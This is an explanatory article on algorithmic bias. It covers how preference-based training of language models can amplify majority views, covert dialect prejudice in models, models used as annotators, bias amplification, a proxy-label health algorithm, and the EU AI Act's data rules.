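loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

The formula does not account for which rater made each choice. Suppose that 70% of raters like blunt advice, 30% like gentle advice, and each rater chooses the preferred kind nine times out of ten. Across all raters, blunt answers win 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons, which gives them a reward 0.66 points higher. The reward would be the same if every rater slightly preferred blunt advice, so it hides the strong disagreement between the two groups.

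The next step turns the weak consensus into a firm rule. Developers train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution is

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β)

With even odds at the start and β = 0.1, the new odds are about 760 to 1, so the model gives blunt advice 99.9% of the time, although almost a third of raters dislike it. With β = 1, it would give blunt advice 66% of the time, but the penalty would also prevent much of the improvement that everyone wants.

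Majority voting would favour blunt advice too, but a pooled reward can also favour an answer that the majority does not prefer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives B the highest reward, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. Without C in the comparisons, A would come first. The standard a model learns therefore depends on which answers the developer offers, as well as on the raters.

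### Who the raters are

OpenAI reported in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that about 40 contractors supplied the ratings and example answers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

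In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, with Americans' answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Models trained only on text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One of them put more than 99% of its probability on approval of President Joe Biden, although Americans were deeply divided. This is consistent with the arithmetic above for training that pushes a model towards the most rewarded answer. The raters' education may explain the direction of the shift, but the researchers could not rerun the training with different raters to check.

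Later datasets record who made each choice. For PRISM, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers. People from different backgrounds raised different topics, and the models' ranking depended on which participants were included. But the conversations were mostly in English, and many countries supplied only a few people, so PRISM provides little information about national averages outside the United States and Britain, where the samples were larger.

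Recruiting a more varied group of raters helps little if the answers they compare are all alike. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, India, France and Italy in 2025 and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A rater who wants an answer based on tradition or religion cannot show that preference by choosing between two secular ones. The researchers therefore had a model write deliberately different answers for their dataset, Community Alignment, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons from 3,196 people in the five countries.

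Companies have not said whether such datasets shape their products. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4 mentions "data-labeling services and paid contractors". OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra says its vendors and "experienced professionals" created some of the data, but does not say how many people took part, where they lived or which languages they spoke. OpenAI also trains on conversations with ChatGPT and Codex users who have not opted out, another group whose make-up is unknown.

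### Prejudice that raters did not see

Raters can only correct what they notice. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested five models for prejudice against speakers of African American English (AAE) without mentioning race. They showed each model tweets in AAE and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, and asked it to describe or make a decision about the writer.

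The models linked African American English (AAE) to words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of other defendants. In an imaginary murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of the others. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave mostly flattering descriptions.

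Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The open prejudice was much weaker in GPT-3.5, but the covert prejudice was not. This is probably because raters can easily spot an insult to Black people and rate it low, but can detect covert prejudice against a speaker only by comparing the model's answers to two versions of the same text. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of human feedback.

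The imaginary trials are far from any real use of the models, but the basic finding extends beyond AAE. In 2025 Minh Duc Bui, Hofmann and others found that more recent models associated speakers of German dialects with negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. Explicitly naming the dialect increased the bias more than presenting text written in it. Training against overt prejudice had apparently addressed racial prejudice in America much better than regional prejudice in Germany.

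### Models as annotators

Models now do much of this rating work. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra was the first model trained with other models in a significant supervisory role, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Researchers also use models to label posts as polite, offensive or hateful. This is inexpensive and avoids human fatigue, but when people disagree about a post, the model's label will match some people's judgments better than others'.

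Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, measured whose ratings models reproduce. They used 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and emails that 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness on a five-point scale. For each text, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from each demographic group:

similarity = 1 − (sum of the gaps between the two cumulative distributions) / 4

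A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they lie entirely at opposite ends of the scale. The score falls more when a model confuses "very offensive" with "not offensive at all" than when it is off by one step.

When given no information about the rater, the models produced ratings closest to those of white and college-educated people. For models trained only on text, average similarity was 0.089 higher for white raters than for Black raters, equivalent to moving more than a third of the ratings by one step. For models also trained to follow instructions, this gap was 0.047. Similarity to men and to women differed by less than 0.01.

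#### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A common remedy is to tell the model to answer as a member of a particular group. One of Occhipinti and colleagues' examples shows how this can go wrong. Four women rated a Reddit comment that swore about laws on women's bodies, and Meta's Llama 70B rated it with and without the instruction to answer as a woman:

| Rating of offensiveness | 1 (none) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very) | Similarity to the women |
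|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% | 0.64 |
| Llama, "woman" | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.67 |

The women disagreed, but the model replaced one uniform answer with another. It first rated the comment fairly offensive, then gave a very high probability that a woman would not mind it. The similarity hardly improved.

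Across all the texts, the instruction had little average effect on models trained to follow instructions, because opposite effects largely cancelled out. It moved the ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. Profiles that combined two traits, such as race and gender, made this worse. Models trained only on text did not show this asymmetry, so instruction training may be a source of it. Developers who use such profiles to represent minorities may therefore get labels that match those minorities less well than labels from a model given no profile.

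In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models label 5,000 online comments using categories such as harassment, violence and propaganda. The comments were in Bangla, a language with far less training text than English. The researchers then changed only the identity in the instructions, for example from male to female, and counted any changed label as bias. The labels often changed, and small changes in the wording of the instructions also had large effects.

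Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labels, which apply a given standard, from descriptive labels, which record people's own views. A prescriptive label should stay the same whatever identity the instructions mention, while a descriptive label should change to match how real people's ratings differ. The models in these two studies often failed both requirements.

Agreement with human labels was also poor. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 42.4% when it labelled comments in the role of a "politician". Some of this disagreement may reflect the difficulty of the task, since people also disagree about such comments.

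#### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

Another approach uses the model's labels for every text and pays people to check some of them. Suppose that a model gives a set of comments an average offensiveness of 2.0, and that older people, on a random sample of the comments, give ratings 0.5 points higher than the model's. The corrected estimate for older people is then 2.5. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, make such a correction separately for each group. In its simplest form, the estimate is

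group average = average of [model's label + (human label − model's label) × *c*/*π*]

Here *c* is 1 if a person also labelled the text and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability of asking a person. Dividing by *π* keeps the estimate unbiased when some texts are more likely than others to get a human label. The method uses this to ask more people from the groups where the model is expected to be most wrong.

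The researchers tested it on 1,000 ratings of offensiveness by people of different ages. The table shows the average error for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in percentage points, and how often a 90% confidence interval contained the group's true average:

| Method | Error, all ages | Error, over 50 | Interval correct, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with a few examples | 14.2 | over 24 | 53% |
| Human checks spread evenly | 3.9 | 5.6 | 95% |
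| More checks where the model errs most | 6.0 | 5.2 | 95% |

Human checks made a large difference, but targeting them added little. For offensiveness, targeting slightly reduced the error for people over 50 but raised the average error across age groups. For politeness, it reduced the error for people over 50 more, from 13.6 points to 11.2, and again raised the average error a little. The targeted method used an average of about 26 ratings from people over 50 for offensiveness and 12 for politeness, so a modest number of human labels can correct a group's average. But the method does not correct the labels of individual posts, which a moderation filter needs.

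### Do more capable models show less of this bias?

Greater capability has not reliably removed these biases, although some have become smaller. Occhipinti and colleagues compared models from the same families, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. When told to answer as members of minority groups, the larger models also gave answers that shifted away from those groups' views. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models understood AAE better and showed less open prejudice against its speakers, but more covert prejudice.

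Hasan and colleagues concluded that larger models did not consistently label Bangla better, and that some smaller ones were more stable. The evidence that small models are better is weak. Their example of a more stable small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had F1 scores just above 41%, about the same as GPT-4o mini's. Companies have not published the sizes of several of the models, and the comparison included no models newer than the generation of OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0.

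GPT-5.2 is far more capable than any of these, yet without examples its 90% confidence intervals for offensiveness contained an age group's true average only 12% of the time. Telling the model the rater's background raised this figure to 13%, and showing it a few human ratings raised the figure to 53%, so part of the problem was missing information. A more capable model may be better at learning a group's standards from examples, but someone still has to collect those examples from the group. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-6 Astra and other models released later in 2026 may behave differently.

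## Would representative data and careful labels remove the bias?

Representative data and careful labels would remove some but not all algorithmic bias. Training can exaggerate a pattern that is correctly recorded in the data, and an accurate label can still measure the wrong thing. "Representative" also has several meanings, and data that are representative in one sense often aren't in another.

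### The argument over a blurred photograph

In June 2020, AI researchers argued publicly about whether bias comes from data. The argument began with PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches for realistic faces that would match the pixelated picture if shrunk to the same size. Many faces would match, so each result is only one possible answer. When a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man.

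PULSE took its faces from StyleGAN, a face generator trained on photographs from Flickr. Part of that collection had far more white men and women than Black women, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of Google's ethical AI team and co-author of *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

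LeCun answered that he had not meant data were the only cause. In the tweets that The Gradient collected, he also listed feature design, model architecture, the training objective and how people use the system. He still considered data the main cause, because modern networks learn from raw inputs the features that engineers used to design by hand. He proposed showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category. Alex Rubinsteyn objected that this is itself an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, thought that blaming the data made it too easy for designers to ignore their own assumptions. The two sides agreed on most of the possible causes but disagreed about which matter most and who should deal with them.

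The evidence from PULSE is mixed. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann started the search from different random points and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama. He used the same StyleGAN model, so PULSE's search method must have contributed to the original result. But PULSE's developers blamed the data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after training on a more diverse collection, the system's accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

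In another reply, El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error. In the simplest case, the effect is the reverse. Suppose 87 people have a skin brightness of 1 and 13 have a brightness of 0. The single value with the smallest squared error is the mean, 0.87. The value with the smallest absolute error is the median, 1, which ignores the minority. El Mhamdi's general point is still correct, because changing the loss function changes the answer even when the data stay the same. Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's error, similarly changes the answer without changing the data.

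### Hooker's case for looking at the model

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021), then a researcher at Google Brain, argued against blaming data alone. She argued that developers can rarely fix the data completely, because they would have to know in advance which characteristics cause trouble and have labels for those characteristics and their proxies. Large image and text datasets seldom have such labels. Many people find questions about their race or gender intrusive, and datasets define racial categories inconsistently.

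Hooker also described choices that make a model worse for rare groups without any change to the data. One is compression, which shrinks a network so that it can run on a phone. Developers delete some of its connections (pruning) or store its numbers less precisely (quantisation). *Smaller Models, Bigger Biases* notes that compression has little effect on overall accuracy, but Hooker and colleagues found that it disproportionately harmed accuracy for rare groups. This harm barely changes the overall figure because rare groups supply few of the test examples.

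Protecting privacy can have a similar effect. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each adjustment, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's data were used. Accuracy falls most for groups with few examples, because the model depends more on each one. Hooker cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which accuracy fell disproportionately for darker-skinned faces and for people who tweet in African American English (AAE).

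The length of training also matters. Networks tend to learn common patterns before unusual ones, so stopping training early may leave rare groups badly served. But with group DRO, stopping early can help the worst-served group.

In all of these examples, the harm falls on groups that are rare in the data, and Hooker attributes the bias that models learn to some groups being over-represented and others under-represented. Her evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that design widens or narrows a gap than for the claim that it creates one. Her practical advice holds either way, since a developer can choose a milder form of compression much faster than anyone can collect and label a new dataset. Compression can also help people find problems, because the examples on which the compressed and original models disagree tend to be difficult ones. People can check those first, without needing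 to know anyone's group.

*On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021) supported Hooker's position, because databases about people reflect existing inequalities and developers often cannot obtain a perfectly balanced one. It also pointed out that changing the model is difficult, because developers need a mathematical definition of fairness to train a model to be fair. The usual definitions cannot all hold at once, so someone still has to choose between them.

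Some bias arises only when people use a system. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* (2021) describes research by Alex Albright on judges in Kentucky who received bail recommendations from software. When the software recommended granting bail, the judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Better training data would not have changed this. *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes* describes a related problem with hypothetical lending software built on purely unbiased data. If the loans are a bad deal and one group takes out more of them, the software can harm that group even though it treats every applicant alike.

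### Why models exaggerate a pattern

Bias amplification, the strengthening of an association during training, can happen even when the data are representative and every label is correct. Suppose that 67% of pictures of people cooking show women, and that a picture gives no other clue to the cook's gender. A model could guess in two ways:

| Way of guessing | "Woman" answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
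| "Woman" every time | 100% | 67% |
| "Woman" for a random 67% of pictures | 67% | 56% |

The second way is right about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56). It preserves the proportions in the data but makes more mistakes, so a developer who wants the most accurate answers will prefer the first.

Real pictures usually contain some clues. If half of them show the cook's gender clearly and the other half give no clue, the most accurate model answers "woman" for

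0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the pictures.

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues found a very similar increase in their 2017 paper *Men Also Like Shopping*. Women were 67% of the cooks in their training pictures and 84% of the cooks in the model's predictions. The even split between clear and unclear pictures is invented, but it shows that a model can produce such an increase just by making the best guess each time.

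The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) credits Zhao and colleagues with the term "bias amplification". It also points out that a model exactly as biased as its data counts as free of amplification. Removing the amplification from the cooking model would bring the share of women back to 67%, not to 50%.

#### When amplification occurs

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used artificial groups to test when amplification occurs. They took collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, and randomly divided the categories into two classes. They then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, so that inverted and normal pictures could represent two groups of people.

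The researchers inverted a share ½ − *ε* of the pictures in class 1 and ½ + *ε* of those in class 2. With *ε* = 0.3, for example, 20% of class 1 and 80% of class 2 were inverted. Inversion was then a useful hint about a picture's class, although it had nothing to do with what the picture showed. They measured the result as follows:

amplification = average of ±(share of a group that the model puts in a class − share of the group that belongs there)

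The average covers every pair of group and class. The sign is plus if the group and class go together in the data and minus if they do not. Suppose that 80% of normal pictures belong to class 1 and the model assigns 85% of them to it, while 20% of inverted pictures belong to class 1 and the model assigns 15% of them to it. The amplification is then 0.05.

When *ε* was 0, inversion and class were not associated, so the models had nothing to amplify. For values between 0 and ½, they consistently amplified the association. At ½, inversion completely revealed the class, so the association could not get stronger. In one dataset the models weakened it slightly, probably because they could not always tell whether a picture was inverted.

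Medium-sized networks amplified the association less than smaller or larger ones did. Hall and colleagues suspected that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to recognise, while large ones can recognise both the object and the inversion and use the inversion to become more confident. Regularisation showed the same pattern. The strength that minimised amplification was almost three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so developers may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

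Amplification also changed during training. Early on, models relied heavily on the group if it was easier to recognise than the class, but weakened the association if the class was easier. Very small and very large training sets led to less amplification than those in between. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) models mathematically how such design choices interact with properties of the data, including group imbalance and wrong labels.

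These experiments support both sides of the 2020 argument. Networks of different sizes amplified the association in the same data to different degrees, so model design matters. But the models amplified nothing when the data contained no association, so removing the association would also have prevented the amplification. For real photographs, that would mean balancing men and women within every activity, which requires labels for gender and activity and makes the collection less representative of who actually cooks. The effects may also differ in size for real groups, since a person's gender is usually harder to recognise than an inverted picture.

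#### Captions and prompts

An unfair comparison can also make a program seem to amplify bias. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written requests called prompts. They compared the proportions of men and women in different occupations in its training pictures and in the pictures it generated. At first the program seemed to amplify the differences considerably.

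Much of this came from a difference between the captions of the training pictures and the researchers' prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, while the prompts did not. Suppose that 100 training pictures show engineers, 20 of them women:

| Caption | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Does not state it | 7 | 70 | 9% |
| All captions | 20 | 80 | 20% |

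If a program learns these captions perfectly, about 9% of the engineers it generates for "a photo of an engineer" will be women, because that is their share among pictures whose captions don't mention gender. Women make up 20% of the engineers in the whole collection, so the program will look as if it has halved their share. When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for such differences, the measured amplification fell sharply.

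This means that the training procedure contributes less to the bias than it seemed, but people who ask for an engineer still see very few women. In the example, the problem would remain even if the pictures matched the profession exactly, because the captions do not resemble the prompts that people write. Developers could add captions that leave out the gender, or have the program vary the gender when a prompt does not specify it.

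### An accurate label for the wrong thing

An accurate label can still cause bias, as happened with one health care algorithm. American health systems use algorithms of this kind to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that affected millions of people. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

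The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. Cost was a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one of interest, in this case illness. Sick people generally need more care, so cost seems a reasonable proxy. But because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

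Suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $1,500 on each illness of a Black patient. A model predicts these costs with perfect accuracy, and patients qualify for help when their predicted cost reaches $12,000. A white patient qualifies with six illnesses, while a Black patient needs eight. This can happen even if the model's data doesn't record race, as long as it includes something related to race, such as a patient's earlier bills.

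Neither more representative sampling nor better annotators would help. Records from more Black patients would only make the model's estimate of the $1,500 more precise, and annotators would have no errors to fix, because the labels came from bills that were correct.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without this bias, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those selected for extra help, up from 17.7%. They then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to try a label that combined cost with health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new label reduced this gap by 84%, so most of the bias came from the choice of label.

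Whether this was a "data problem" depends on how one uses the term. The label is part of the training data, so LeCun's supporters could count the case as evidence for their view. But the usual checks on data, such as counting the members of each group or looking for wrong labels, would have missed the problem. The mistake was in choosing what to predict, which Hooker's supporters could just as well call a design choice. Using arrest records to measure crime has the same weakness, because arrests also depend on where the police look.

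### What should the data represent?

Even with the right label, a developer has to decide whose examples to include. The data could match the whole population or the people who will use the system, contain equal numbers from each group, or reflect a fairer world than the present one.

These aims can lead to opposite decisions. Imagine a city that wants software to take down the address when someone calls an ambulance. Speakers of a minority dialect are 10% of the residents but make 30% of the calls, because more of them have untreated illnesses. Program A gets the address wrong in 4% of the majority's calls and 20% of the dialect speakers' calls. Program B gets it wrong in 8% and 10%. The city tests both programs on recorded calls and chooses the one with fewer errors overall:

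| What the test calls represent | Dialect speakers' share | Errors, program A | Errors, program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| Callers | 30% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Equal groups | 50% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| A city where both groups are equally healthy | 10% | 5.6% | 8.2% |

Program A wins if the test represents the residents, and program B wins if it represents the callers or gives each group equal weight. The last row describes a fairer city, where dialect speakers would be as healthy as everyone else and make only 10% of the calls. A test based on that city favours the program that gets a fifth of their addresses wrong, so data that represent a fairer world can harm people in the present one. Representing a fairer world may be more reasonable with pictures, as when Google decided to show more women in its search results for "CEO".

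The test calls should ideally match the ambulance service's callers, since they will depend on the software. The city could also look at each group's error rate separately. This avoids having to weight the groups, but the city would still have to decide whether a ten-point improvement for dialect speakers is worth a four-point loss for everyone else. The training calls don't need to match the callers. Based on Rolf and colleagues' scaling law, including a larger share of dialect calls than the service receives may improve the program.

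The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that none of these choices is neutral. According to the summary of her argument in *Five views on the foundations of data science*, simply modelling the patterns in the data is as much a value judgement as trying to correct them. Birhane adds that developers should not make such choices alone. In the ambulance example, dialect speakers might point out what the table omits, such as how many of them give up before finishing a call.

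### The costs of collecting more data

Collecting more data about a group to fix its absence from a dataset can harm the group's members. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* describes an allegation that Google sent contractors to large American cities to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in return for $5 gift cards. Such photographs would make face software more accurate for dark-skinned people, but someone who badly needs five dollars is not in a good position to refuse and may not learn what the company will do with the picture.

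Getting proper consent from the people in a dataset is possible, but it limits the dataset's size. Sony AI's FHIBE includes 1,981 people, which is enough to test a face recognition system but far too few to train one from scratch.

Greater accuracy may also be unwelcome to a group that has reason to fear the technology. Training face recognition software on more photographs of a minority should reduce false matches among its members, which protects innocent people from suspicion, but it also makes the software better at tracking members of that minority. If the photographs end up in the database that police search, they add false matches.

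To check for bias, developers usually need to know which group each person belongs to. Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* lists several risks of collecting this information. Companies may put people in the wrong category, fail to keep the data secure, or use it in ways people did not expect. The risks are greatest for groups that already face discrimination, such as people of colour and LGBT people.

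One safeguard is to add random noise to the totals, so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. The noise also distorts error rates most for small groups. Suppose it typically changes the number of errors in a group by 20. This changes the error rate by 0.2 percentage points for a group of 10,000 people, but by 10 points for a group of 200, which could easily hide a serious problem or suggest one that doesn't exist.

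Another paper from the same organisation, *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, repeats a broader criticism that efforts to remove bias from datasets and algorithms address only some kinds of bias and can draw attention away from more serious harms. For example, a city might spend a year collecting photos of faces to improve its facial recognition cameras without ever considering whether it should have them.

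### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will create legal duties on some of these questions. Article 10 covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include software used to rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, and AI in certain products, such as medical devices. The list of high-risk uses does not include hate speech filters or image generators.

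The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training and testing data to suit the task, be "sufficiently representative" and have as few mistakes and gaps as possible. These requirements depend on the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the developer intends the system to be used on, and must take account of the place and setting. In the ambulance example, this suggests that the data should represent the callers rather than the residents.

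Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" and does not require equal error rates. Representative data can still leave a model unreliable for a small group, as with Suresh and Guttag's pregnant patients. A separate duty may cover such cases. Developers must examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take suitable measures against any they find. This applies especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a filter drives away the people whose posts it hides.

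Article 10 also covers how developers label data and combine annotators' answers. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the developers of the health care algorithm would have had to state that they were using cost to measure illness. The rule does not guarantee that anyone will notice a bad assumption, but it gives regulators a statement they can question.

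None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

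The same regulation changed the rule on sensitive data. European privacy law restricts the use of information about race, religion, health and similar matters, which developers may need to find bias. The original Article 10 let developers of high-risk systems use this information for that purpose in exceptional cases. The amendment replaced that paragraph with a wider permission in a new Article 4a, which already applies and also covers developers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems. A public office could rely on it to check whether software that scores permit applications disadvantages an ethnic minority, but Article 4a does not oblige anyone outside the high-risk rules to check.

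The organisation may use the sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the task. It must protect the data, limit who can see them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It also must not give other parties access to the data, which may make independent audits harder. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.
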